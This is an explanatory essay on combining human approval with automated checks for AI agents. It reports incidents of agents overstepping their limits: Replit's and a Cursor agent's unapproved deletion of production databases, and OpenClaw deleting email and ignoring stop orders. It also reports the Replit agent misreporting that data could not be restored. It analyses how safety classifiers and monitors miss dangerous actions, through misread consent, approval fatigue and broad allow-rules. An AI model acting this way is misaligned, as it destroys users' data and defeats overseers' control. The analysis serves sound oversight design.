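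Double-checking between people has a similar weakness. A second nurse who reads the first nurse's dose calculation may repeat an error that she could find by calculating the dose herself. The comparison applies only partly to the shop. Two nurses can each assume that the other has been careful, but in the shop only the supervisor and whoever maintains the rules can assume this of each other, and they may never speak. The supervisor may not know that the maintainers have exempted the refunds she approves.

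The shop can look for written signs that one check is relying on the other, such as a reviewer's note that "the system will check this" or a rule that skips approved refunds. Reliance may also be growing if both checks reject fewer refunds while the nightly comparison with returned goods finds as many faulty payments as before. To prevent this reliance, the shop should make each check fully responsible for specific questions. For example, the supervisor alone would judge whether the photograph shows damage, and validation alone would check whether the order has already had a refund.

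### An AI judge accepts the approval as permission

Suppose the supervisor has approved $40 for the chipped mixer bowl, and the agent then proposes a $60 goodwill credit for the same customer. The shop's AI judge receives the conversation, including the approval, but no fixed rule has matched that approval to the credit. The judge may correctly identify the credit as a payment outside the refund policy and still allow it, because it wrongly infers from the $40 approval that the supervisor has permitted the credit too.

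Anthropic found this kind of error in Claude Code's auto mode. In most of the missed dangerous actions the company examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger, such as a deletion or a force-push (a command that can overwrite the history of shared code). But it wrongly accepted something else in the session as consent. For example, one user had asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (pull request) but hadn't mentioned a force-push. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier.

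Anthropic's finding demonstrates the mechanism, but the company didn't test the reversed order. It ran the classifier on recorded actions that employees had denied or that drew attention later, and didn't compare the classifier's verdicts with and without an earlier human approval of the same action. The sample also contained only about nine misses, so "most" could mean as few as five. It is unknown whether putting a person first would make the error more frequent.

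Delegation between agents can create a similar false impression of consent. When one Claude Code agent gives a task to another, its instruction appears where a user's message normally would. A classifier that monitors only the second agent would therefore treat the task as the user's request. To prevent this, Anthropic checks the task when it is delegated, while it is still clear that an agent chose it.

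Anthropic tried to fix the problem of misread consent by changing the classifier's instructions, but reports that it found no wording whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. It also tried giving the classifier only the tool calls, without the user's messages. This version missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly requested.

The shop can avoid much of this difficulty because its supervisor approves exact refunds, while Claude Code's users give loose instructions. Ordinary code can check whether an approval matches a refund, and the AI judge doesn't need to see the approval to decide whether the refund looks suspicious. If validation runs first, no approval of the current refund exists yet, though the conversation may contain earlier approvals that the judge could misread.

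The judge should also see the exact fields of the proposed call. Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 language models as approvers. The models caught 30% of harmful requests when they read the agent's own description and 98% when trusted software displayed the actual call. When shown the actual call, they also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, mostly because of placeholder text in the test material.

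Misread consent can be recognised in the judge's written reason when the judge identifies a danger and then cites an approval for something else. The shop can test for this by running past proposals through the judge twice, once with the record of earlier approvals and once without. If the judge allows the $60 credit only when it receives the supervisor's approval of the $40 credit, that approval is wrongly affecting the verdict.

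### What a second round of checks can repair

Before the money leaves, the shop can repair a stale approval by validating the final version and then asking the supervisor to approve it again, which is the usual sequence. Validation alone is not enough, because in the mixer example it ran again and the $400 passed. A new approval alone could also fail, because the supervisor might not notice that a colleague had refunded the order an hour earlier. The extra reviews cost about $62 for the 31 corrected refunds in every 1,000.

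Checking a request again doesn't reveal side effects it doesn't mention. In the example from Zhang and colleagues, a company approves a change to an invoice's status, and the database automatically adds a notification that nobody approved. The request doesn't change after approval, so a second review would find nothing wrong. Their system, EffectMatch, holds the database changes open, compares them with the approved result and cancels them if they differ. In tests on twelve business tasks, it stopped the mismatch in all 39 combinations of task and planted fault and let every correct run finish. It can cancel changes only where the database can hold them open. If an external payment has already gone through, EffectMatch can only stop the work that depends on it.

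Repeating the same checks also does little to fix reliance between them. A supervisor who expected validation to find the faults will probably expect that again, and software with loosened rules will pass the same refund again. The shop has to restore the rules or ask someone who hasn't seen the first decision. If an AI judge misreads consent, renewing the approval could make matters worse by adding another approval to the conversation for it to misread.

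Neither step recovers the hours the supervisor has spent on duplicate orders and bad formats, or the $360 already received by the mixer's buyer, whom the shop would have to ask to return it. If the supervisor reads a customer's full card number because redaction runs after her review, a second round can keep the number out of the message but can't undo the disclosure to her. Anything she doesn't need therefore has to be redacted before she opens the request.

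## What goes wrong when automated validation is missing

If the shop switches off automated validation, it pays 15 faulty refunds in every 1,000 instead of 3, as calculated earlier. The extra 12 cost $960, and the supervisor reads 59 more refunds at a cost of $118. Validation would have cost $10. But without it, about 18 fewer honest customers have their refunds stopped.

This estimate assumes that she still catches 70% of the faults without automated checks. She probably can't keep that up, because an agent can produce requests faster than she can read them, and many faults don't show in what she reads.

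### More requests than she can read, and less than she needs to see

A reviewer who spends two minutes on each refund needs 33 hours to review 1,000. If the agent's output doubles and her hours stay the same, she has one minute for each. She can let the queue grow, approve some refunds without reading them, or read them all faster. Checking the second thousand with software would cost another $10.

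Some faults would escape her however long she looked at the screen:

| Fault | What she sees | Check that would find it |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague refunded the order an hour ago | An ordinary $80 refund | A search of past refunds |
| The order belongs to another customer | A plausible order number | A comparison of the order and customer records |
| The payment tool now expects dollars instead of cents | "8000", as usual | A comparison of the converted amount with the price |

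She can look up the first two herself, but such routine checks took 90 seconds of each two-minute review in the earlier example. A hurried reviewer will probably skip them first, because an unchecked refund looks the same as a checked one. She would miss the third fault unless someone told her that the tool had changed.

Users of coding agents have the same difficulty. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 reports, the approval prompt gave the user too little information because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. A prompt for `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets any code in that script run. Software can check more than the prompt shows. For example, if an agent writes a file and then runs it, Anthropic instructs the auto mode classifier to judge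 what the file would do.

### Approval fatigue

A tired reviewer may stop reading approval prompts or turn them off. In 80 of the 290 reports, users had turned on automatic approval, often called "YOLO mode", to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. People who report a problem aren't a random sample of users, so these counts don't measure how common automatic approval is.

According to Anthropic's usage figures, by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts bypassed. A pipeline whose only check is human approval can therefore unintentionally end up with no check.

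*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving. Such approval is easy to mistake for trust. The supervisor's approval of 200 refunds in a row is weak evidence that the refunds were sound, and a poor reason to exempt the next 200 from review.

Refusing requests can also come to seem pointless. One practitioner in the same study refused several permission requests, but the agent continued by another approach, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether the agent still respected the limit. A person who refuses one request at a time has to recognise each new route to the same result, whereas a fixed limit in the payment service would apply to every route.

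### One dangerous command among ordinary prompts

Anthropic's test with 1,053 paid testers also shows how people's attention changed over a session. A research vendor hired the testers for a coding study in an environment built for the purpose. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary prompt. Approving it never ran anything dangerous.

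The overall catch rates were 13.6% for the testers and 89% for the classifier. Testers refused about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same.

This decline fits approval fatigue, but fatigue can explain only part of the result. Even early in a session, testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands, so on these figures shorter sessions and more breaks would raise the catch rate to about 17% at best. Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized the position of the dangerous prompt. If it didn't, the testers who had answered 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start.

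The result also calls for caution because Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial interest in the outcome. The testers may have been careless because they had no code of their own to lose, or more careful than usual because they knew they were being evaluated. They reviewed single commands, so the result doesn't cover plans or finished work. Anthropic also doesn't report how many ordinary commands the testers refused. A tester who refused everything would have scored 100%, so the catch rate alone doesn't measure how well people told good commands from bad.

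Human reviewers did much better in a smaller study. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who approved or rejected each action blocked about 60% of this overreach. When a model reviewed the actions instead, it blocked about 54%, a difference that chance could easily explain.

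The study conditions favoured Yan's participants. They had only 18 decisions to make, and more than a third of the actions they reviewed were overreach, while Anthropic's testers each met one dangerous command among many ordinary ones. The 13.6% is therefore better read as the catch rate of people clicking through routine prompts than as a limit on human ability. Still, even under the easier conditions, Yan's participants missed about 40% of the overreach.

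Yan's third group shows that reducing the number of prompts isn't enough to stop overreach. These participants set a rule in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and answered an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18. Yet the share of overreach they blocked was 20 percentage points lower than among people who reviewed every action. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that ran in this group.

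The groups differed in several ways, so Yan can't say which feature caused the difference. But an "ask" rule only sends the action back to the person without testing it. If the shop adds the rule "ask the supervisor before paying", it adds human review but still has no automated validation.

### How much each layer adds

In Anthropic's test, the classifier alone stopped 89.0% of commands. Also requiring the testers' approval would have raised that share to only 89.6%.

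Even if the testers' errors had been independent of the classifier's, the combined rate would only have been

1 − (0.864 × 0.110) = 0.905

The two numbers in brackets are the testers' and the classifier's miss rates. The testers therefore added so little mainly because they refused so few commands of any kind, and only in small part because they shared the classifier's blind spots. A reviewer who caught 70% of dangerous commands, independently of the classifier, would have stopped about 81 of the 116 that the classifier missed and raised the combined catch rate to 96.7%.

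The benefit of a second layer also depends heavily on which layer a team already has. Adding the classifier to these testers raises the share of commands stopped from 13.6% to 89.6%, but a team that already has the classifier gains less than one percentage point by adding the testers.

The figures don't show that a human second layer is useless in general, because the testers saw the dangerous command among unfiltered prompts. Anthropic didn't test how they would treat a short queue of doubtful cases. Claude Code creates something closer to such a queue by returning to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. A user who has answered few prompts by then might read the next one carefully, though the study didn't test this.

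The calculation also applies only to these two layers. A second automated check may add much more if it has information that the first one lacks. A rule with access to the shop's order records can find a duplicate refund that neither the supervisor nor an AI judge could detect from the request alone.

### When reviewers can't keep up with finished work

Reviewing finished work takes longer than answering a prompt, so a rise in volume affects reviewers differently. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, engineers were opening 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so the load per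 reviewer had roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests | Earlier in the study | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| With an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while silent approvals per reviewer roughly doubled. The shares and the growth in volume together imply that the number of pull requests with a human comment rose by about two-thirds, not much more than the number of reviewers did. Each person's capacity for detailed review seems to have stayed about the same. However, a silent approval doesn't prove inattention, because a reviewer can read a change carefully and have nothing to say.

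Detailed review also became slower. For pull requests that received a written comment, the slowest tenth previously took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company kept up by letting more changes skip detailed human review.

The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, whereas one would expect it to rise if thinner review had let many more faults through. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. In the week after engineers merged a change labelled as AI-authored, bug fixes became more common, but so did new features, by almost the same amount. These findings count against the simple account that reviewers fall behind and quality collapses.

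However, the company did have automated validation. It added automated review as human review thinned, and the software may have caught faults that people no longer looked for. The measures are also coarse. A merge rate partly reflects how strict the reviewers are, and a count of reversals leaves out unnoticed defects and code that will be hard to maintain. He and colleagues therefore rule out a sudden drop in quality but not a slow one. Their evidence most strongly supports the narrower claim that human attention didn't grow with the volume of work.

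### Security reports at the curl project

The curl project had no automated validation to reduce the load on its volunteers. curl is a free program for transferring data, with perhaps 30 billion installations. From 2019, the project paid rewards for reports of security flaws, up to $10,000 for a critical one. AI then made it easy to write a convincing report without finding a flaw, and volunteers had to investigate each claim. They were in much the same position as someone supervising an agent without automated validation, although the reports came from outsiders rather than from an agent the project ran.

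Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, writes in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that the project was receiving about two security reports a week. About 20% were "AI slop", his term for worthless AI-generated reports, and only about 5% of all reports described a genuine vulnerability. Three or four of the security team's seven members spent between 30 minutes and three hours each on every report.

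Each report therefore took the curl team 1.5 to 12 hours of work. With one genuine report in 20, the team spent 30 to 240 hours for each real flaw. In earlier years, when more than 15% of reports were genuine, the same effort per report would have meant less than 10 hours per real flaw at the low end and less than 80 at the high end. Some team members had only about three hours a week for curl, so one false report could use up all of that time.

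*Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) covers a talk in which Stenberg described the project's first measures, which were aimed at the people sending the reports. A form asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. Banned users could open new accounts. The project ended the rewards in January 2026.

Unlike Anthropic's testers, who let bad items through, the curl team rejected about 95% of the reports, and Stenberg doesn't describe any false report that the team accepted. But reviewing the reports took up the team's time and exhausted its members. Careful reviewers can protect a project from bad submissions, but their work grows with every submission, and nothing in the process limits how many arrive.

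The problem continued even after the reports improved. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*, counted seven new reports in a week, of which the team confirmed one. The reports were of high quality, but reporters were still describing ordinary bugs and unclear documentation as security flaws. The project was soon receiving more than one report a day, most of them long and detailed, and Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* that he was spending almost all his days on them. The maintainers then refused all vulnerability reports for July 2026.

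Many of the newer reports were correct. Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, announced that the October release would fix 22 flaws, one of them high-severity. Automated validation would have helped more in 2025 than in 2026, because it spares reviewers only the reports it can reject. When most reports deserve attention, the project needs more reviewers or a way to rank the reports.

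### A function that did not exist

One of the false reports mentioned a function that did not exist in curl, an error that software could have found before anyone read the report. In May 2025, a reporter claimed to have found a new way to attack curl's handling of HTTP/3, a protocol for web traffic. The report looked credible. It included a demonstration of the attack, details of the test setup and fake output from a debugger, a tool for inspecting a running program. Stenberg said he wasted far too much time on it.

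A bug report can refer to an invented function, just as a list of references can include an invented article. When the text is polished, a reader cannot tell without looking up the source. A program can search curl's roughly 180,000 lines of code for a function's name almost instantly, so a pipeline could run this search when a report arrives and hold any report that refers to a missing function. Software can check an agent's research summaries in the same way by looking up each title and identifier in a library catalogue.

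Such a check should return the report with the missing name marked rather than reject it, since an honest reporter may have misspelled the name or meant a function in another program. The check also establishes only whether the source exists. A report can name a real function but describe a flaw it doesn't have, and a summary can cite a real article for a claim the article doesn't make. A reviewer still has to read the sources, but no longer has to search for ones that don't exist.

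AI tools can also produce good reports when someone checks their output before submitting it. Stenberg has used them to find more than 100 bugs in curl that other methods had missed, and a skilled person decided whether each finding was real and important. The people who sent the false reports skipped that step and left the checking to the curl team.

### When a person can manage alone

Human review without automated validation can be reasonable when there are few items and each one justifies real investigation. Anthropic, for example, doesn't consider its own classifier a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. The classifier misses 17% of real dangerous actions, and the company concedes that someone who carefully reviews every action before approving it might be worse off relying on the classifier. The 13.6% catch rate comes from people working through routine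 prompts, so it doesn't contradict this.

Suppose the shop's agent also drafts settlements with suppliers, five a month at $5,000 each. The supervisor spends an hour on each one, reading the contract and calling the supplier. If 6 of the year's 60 settlements are faulty and she misses one fault in ten, the shop can expect to lose $3,000 a year. An AI judge that stopped 80% of the faults she missed would save $2,400 of that. If the judge cost more than it saved to build and maintain, the shop would do better without it. But for ordinary refunds, validation saves more than $1,000 per 1,000 requests.

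A miss rate of one in ten may be too low. In the mammogram experiment described earlier, radiologists missed 12% of the cancers even in the laboratory, where half the cases had cancer. Neither Anthropic nor Yan measured reviewers who had an hour for each decision and a personal stake in the result, so the case for relying on such reviewers rests more on reasoning than on data.

The easiest automated checks are worth running even when there are few items to review. After an hour reading the contract, the supervisor may know exactly what the shop owes and still overlook two swapped digits in the supplier's bank account number. A rule that compares the number with the supplier's record would catch the mistake with almost no effort.

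## What goes wrong when human review is missing

If the shop removes its supervisor but keeps automated validation, it pays 10 faulty refunds in every 1,000 instead of 3. The seven extra refunds cost $560, but the shop no longer spends $1,882 on her reviews, so it saves $1,322 overall. It also stops fewer honest customers. Removing human review can be sensible for small, ordinary payments.

However, this calculation treats every fault as an $80 mistake. In the earlier example of the plan with the wrong batch number, all 300 refunds passed the rules, and the shop stood to lose $24,000. If the supervisor would have caught that mistake, one such plan cancels the saving on about 18,000 refunds. The value of human review therefore depends heavily on rare, expensive errors that software can't detect.

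### Deliberate removal and gradual loss

Some teams remove human review on purpose. They choose which actions need no approval, know who made that decision, and put an automated check in place, such as Claude Code's auto mode or Codex's AI reviewer, Auto-review. In other teams, users add exceptions one at a time to avoid interruptions, until the human reviewer sees few of the actions that matter. Because nobody decided to remove human review, these teams haven't added an automated check to replace it.

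Gradual loss of human review seems to be common among Claude Code's active command-line users. About half of them had allow-rules for shell commands by June 2026. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow every command for an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because an interpreter can run almost any program. Nearly everyone with an allow-rule has one this broad if these are percentages of all active users, but just under half do if they are percentages of users with rules.

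Anthropic also found that 62% of users had bypassed prompts altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. This figure is harder to interpret because it groups users who once exempted a harmless command with users who never see a prompt.

Even experts set rules that let commands run without review. Some Codex users at OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python". Trębacz and colleagues also found a configuration file that always allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex with approvals switched off. They attribute such rules to frustration with the default mode, which stops for routine network requests and simple scripts.

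Auto mode ignores broad allow rules but leaves them in the settings file, so they apply again when the user switches to another mode. Someone who returns to manual approval for a delicate job may therefore have less protection than in auto mode, because Python commands covered by those rules run with neither a classifier nor a prompt. A team that adopts auto mode should delete the old rules.

A standing permission can also cover more than the user realises. Mint's *From OpenAI to Meta Muse, AI agents are making decisions without humans* describes how Meta's agent Muse accepted a $600 offer for technology reviewer Matt Robb's keyboard in September 2026 and gave the buyer his pickup address. Robb later realised he had chosen "Always" on a permission prompt, but he had expected Muse to ask him before accepting an offer. Meta denied any breach of its privacy controls and promised a clearer prompt.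 In the shop, a standing permission should state the action, the limit and the end date, such as refunds of up to $50 to the original card until the end of the month.

Human review can also be lost when an agent inherits an employee's access. In December 2025, a fault interrupted an AWS service that customers use to track their costs. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times reported that AI tools at AWS had the same permissions as the engineers using them, and that the engineers didn't need the second approval that such changes normally require. Amazon disputes that AI caused the interruption. It blames a misconfigured role, which it says could have caused the same problem with any tool or a manual change. Afterwards, the company made peer review mandatory for production access, which suggests that one person could previously make such a change without a colleague's approval.

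### What the user meant

Automated checks can compare an action with a request, but they can't recover a decision that the user never expressed. Anthropic gives an example adapted from its internal incident log. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a project's code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected those whose names matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on her own computer.

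Auto mode would block this deletion because the request is vague and the action is irreversible. Under its instructions, anything the agent chooses for itself is unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and a question like "can we fix this?" doesn't count as permission to start.

Blocking the command protects the branches, but it is a false alarm if the user did mean the shared ones. Only she can say which branches she meant, even if software can detect that her request is ambiguous. A pipeline with nobody to ask has to refuse such requests, choose a safer interpretation or guess.

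A classifier is better at catching actions that exceed a request when the request is specific. At Anthropic, a user asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control of the account. Auto mode's classifier blocked the action because the role clearly didn't match the request. Teams that want to rely less on human review can start by having users write more specific requests.

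Model developers are still working on the same problem. OpenAI cancelled the planned October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, says in Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization".

### Whether the target is the right one

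An agent can understand the request and still act on the wrong target. In another of Anthropic's examples, a user said "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, even though it could have belonged to someone else.

A fixed rule could prevent that mistake by comparing the job's owner with the user. It wouldn't help if she had two jobs with similar names, because both would pass. The auto mode classifier can't tell which job she meant either, because it doesn't receive the search results.

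Sometimes the supervisor is also the wrong person to ask. Suppose a customer has bought two blenders at different prices and writes that "my blender" arrived broken. Both orders are hers, and neither has been refunded. If the pipeline sends the case to the supervisor, the supervisor has to guess which blender broke unless the customer's photograph shows the model. The agent should ask the customer which blender she means before it proposes a refund.

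### Harmless steps that add up to harm

Actions that each pass validation can still cause harm together. Suppose the agent refunds a customer $80 for a broken blender, sends her a replacement worth $80 and adds a $20 goodwill credit. The refund doesn't exceed the purchase price, the replacement is for a damaged item, and the credit is within its limit. Together they cost the shop $180 for one $80 blender. A rule that caps the total value of refunds, replacements and credits on an order would stop this, but only if someone had thought to write it.

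OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the internal use of a model that works alone for long periods. OpenAI found that individual steps could look acceptable while the whole sequence led to something nobody would have approved. The company paused access and added a monitor that examines the entire run. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who reviews the session and decides whether to continue.

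OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of tasks in which the model had previously taken unwanted actions. The safeguards caught considerably more of these actions than before, and OpenAI rated the ones they missed as low severity. The comparison is approximate because the model doesn't behave identically in each replay. The severity ratings may also be too low. One missed action was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on that machine, but it timed out before it ran.

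Restoring human approval for each action wouldn't solve this problem. A supervisor who approved the refund on Monday, the replacement on Tuesday and the credit on Wednesday could make the same mistake as the software. To prevent this, the shop should show her everything it has already given the customer for that order.

### How often automated judgement fails

OpenAI tested how well Auto-review recognises overeager actions, in which the agent goes beyond what the user wanted while trying to help. The test covered unintended data transfers, weakened security settings and irreversible operations. Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review denied 90.3% of the overeager actions and missed the other 9.7%.

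OpenAI used synthetic cases because its own traffic contains too few dangerous actions. Real cases may be less clear-cut, and Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of a small set of real ones. The two companies used different tests, so the figures don't show which product is better.

Auto-review's recall also doesn't count actions that the sandbox already allows, such as deleting the wrong file in a folder where the agent may write. On another test, with prompt injections, its recall was 99.3% for three kinds of attack but 90.2% when OpenAI included others, such as destructive deletions and altered data. Trębacz and colleagues say that most of the additional misses weren't serious, and that their researchers often thought so too. Whether an action is serious enough to stop is partly a matter of judgement, and another team may decide differently.

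OpenAI reports that Auto-review approved 99.1% of requests in a sample that users had approved. This shows that it seldom interrupts work that users would allow, but it doesn't prove that the requests were safe. Trębacz and colleagues say that users sometimes approve commands they don't fully understand.

Suppose Auto-review examines 72,000 requests, of which 72 are overeager. If it catches 90.3% of those, it would let about seven run. A person who caught 60%, like the participants in Yan's experiment, would let about 29 run. To do better than Auto-review, a human reviewer working alone would have to read all 72,000 requests and catch more than 90.3% of the overeager ones.

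### The case for removing the reviewer

Anthropic's data from real use provide the best evidence that replacing human approval can reduce harm. The company examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data for training and analysis.

A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Severity ranged from a reversible change on the user's own machine (0) to irreversible damage across a company (10), with deleting rows from a production database at 7. Among manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained harm of at least level 7 that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Auto mode also did better at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

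The result is in the same direction as that of the study of paid testers, and it comes from people doing their own work. It may understate auto mode's advantage, because auto mode lets Claude work for longer without interruption, so each session may contain more actions that could go wrong.

But the percentages describe only flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions its systems flagged in each mode. If they flagged 1,000 of 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of 100,000 auto mode sessions, then at the reported rates, 63 manual sessions and 72 auto mode sessions would contain serious unrequested harm. Auto mode would be slightly worse overall, despite a much lower rate of harm among its flagged sessions. This would be true if the systems flagged auto mode sessions more than 2.6 times as often as manual ones, which may be unlikely, but the published figures don't rule it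 out. They also leave out any harm in unflagged sessions.

The grading could favour auto mode too. The grader had to decide how explicitly the user had requested an action, and misreading consent was the main error Anthropic found in its classifier. If the grader makes the same error, it will count some of the classifier's misses as harm the user requested and leave them out of the 2.4%. Anthropic could test this by having people grade a sample of sessions without knowing which mode they came from, but it reports no such test.

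Users also weren't assigned to a mode at random. Auto mode became the default for some plans only in August, so in May and June the users or their administrators had chosen it. Some people may have kept manual approval for production systems because the work was dangerous. Manual sessions would then contain more serious harm even if the two methods were equally good. Broad allow-rules were also common, so some sessions that Anthropic counted as manually approved may have included commands that nobody saw.

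On this evidence, a good classifier is fairly likely to be safer than a person who approves routine commands by habit. The evidence doesn't show that a team should dismiss a careful reviewer, or that a classifier alone is safer than a classifier followed by a person who reads a few selected actions. The results also apply only to coding. In an update of 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on three of its plans, but noted that its published data concern Claude Code.

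### The people both companies keep

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has removed people completely. Claude Code returns to manual approval after repeated blocks, or ends the process if it is running without an interface where it can ask the user. Codex stops after repeated denials, and OpenAI's monitor for long runs alerts the user.

These fallbacks bring in a person only after the classifier denies an action, so they don't catch actions it wrongly allows. They are useful when an agent is stuck or keeps trying to do something forbidden.

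Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. This protects against some of the classifier's misses, because the type of action triggers the review regardless of the classifier's verdict. The shop could similarly require approval for every refund above $500, including those the AI judge marks as safe.

Adobe and Nuro, two of Anthropic's own examples, run agents in auto mode without approving individual commands, but engineers still review the finished pull requests. Unlike a pull request, a refund goes through without review unless the shop adds that stage, perhaps by holding the day's refunds until a supervisor has checked the list.

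That may be the best compromise for the shop. The shop would save most of the $1,882 by not paying for individual reviews, but would still have a chance to notice 300 refunds for the wrong batch. Reading a plan costs $5 in the earlier example, so the shop could afford to read every plan that covers many customers.

### Two deletions without approval

In two well-documented cases, an agent deleted a company's production data despite instructions to wait for a person. Nothing outside the agent enforced those instructions.

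In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an agent from Replit, a company that lets people build software by describing what they want. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database during a "code and action freeze", which should have prevented any change to production systems. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it said it had run unauthorised commands and violated an instruction not to proceed without human approval.

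A language model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence. This agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it himself. SaaStr, the software community that Lemkin founded, notes that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, did confirm the deletion and called it unacceptable.

Both the customer and the company that hosted the data gave first-hand accounts of the 2026 case. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane describes what happened on 24 April to his company, PocketOS, which makes booking and payment software for car rental firms. An agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's staging environment, a separate copy for testing. It found a credential that didn't match and tried to fix this by deleting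 a storage volume at Railway, the hosting company.

To delete the data, the agent used an access token it had found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token for managing web domains, but it also allowed the deletion of production data. A single call took nine seconds to delete the database and the backups stored with it. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy, and the next morning customers arrived to collect cars for which the rental firms had no bookings. Crane and his clients spent the day reconstructing reservations from payment records, calendars and emails.

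Nobody had requested or approved the deletion. In its written explanation, the agent quoted a rule against destructive git commands "unless the user explicitly requests them", and Crane says the rule matches Cursor's published instructions and his own project rules. Git manages versions of code, so someone reading the rule literally could argue that it didn't cover databases. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's account, which agrees that nobody had told the agent to delete a database and that the interface it used carried out the deletion immediately. Railway's dashboard, which people use, asked for confirmation and allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion.

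Crane writes that every token had full authority, but Abdelwahab says that Railway offered narrower tokens and didn't make the choice obvious. Railway also kept separate disaster backups and later recovered all the data.

A human approval step would have helped only if it had named the production database and the service that depended on it. The agent's command identified the volume by a string of letters and numbers, and the agent had assumed that deleting it would affect only staging. A tired developer could have made the same assumption and approved the command.

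Instructions can also disappear during a run. Willison (2026) reproduces Summer Yue's account of using the agent OpenClaw on her email. She told it to suggest which messages to archive or delete, and to take no action without her approval. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the software condensed the earlier conversation to make room, and she believes this removed her instruction. The agent began deleting messages in bulk. It ignored the messages she sent from her phone telling it to stop, so she had to run to the computer. OpenAI also found that its models retained instructions less well during long runs. The code that executes an action should therefore enforce any approval requirement, so that it still applies if the agent loses the instruction.

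### What would have stopped the deletions without a person

Automated limits could have prevented all three losses, or made them easy to reverse, even with nobody watching:

| Case | Where the approval rule was | Limit that needs no reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | Instructions to the agent | A database login that can't change production data |
| PocketOS | Cursor's instructions and the project rules | A token that can manage only web domains |
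| Yue's inbox | A message in the conversation | Email access without permission to delete |

Replit chose this kind of limit. According to its documentation, the agent now works on a development database, and for most apps it can read production data only through a copy it can't change. Tom's Hardware quotes Masad as saying that the separation would prevent such deletions "categorically". That claim is reasonable for commands the agent runs during its own session. But the published app still uses the production database, so if the agent writes code that deletes the wrong rows, that code can delete production data once the user publishes it. Tests on realistic data, or a person who reads the change before publication, would have to catch the error.

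Railway now delays every deletion by 48 hours, including deletions of backups and deletions made through the interface that the agent used. The delay works even if the agent has a powerful token and has misunderstood the task, but someone must notice the deletion within two days. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so the delay would have been more than enough in his case. A small error in old records might go unnoticed for much longer.

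Crane also wants a confirmation step that an agent can't complete by itself. He suggests typing the volume's name, or approving the deletion by text message or email. Typing the name is the weakest of these, because an agent that can send the deletion command can usually type a name too. Email has the same weakness if the agent can read the user's inbox. The approval should come through an account or device that the agent can't use.

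Such limits are less useful when deletion is part of the job. Yue wanted to clear out her inbox, and an agent without permission to delete could only have given her a list. For a task like hers, the software could hold the list until she approves it, then delete only those messages. It could also keep them in a folder for 30 days before deleting them, so she could recover a message she had approved by mistake.

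## Why these failures go unnoticed and how to find them

When the shop's pipeline loses a check, for example because the fraud service fails open, refunds still go out on time, the software reports no error, and nobody has a reason to look. A check that crashes and stops the queue is much easier to notice. If the fraud service fails closed at nine in the morning, customers will be asking about their money by the afternoon, and someone will repair it.

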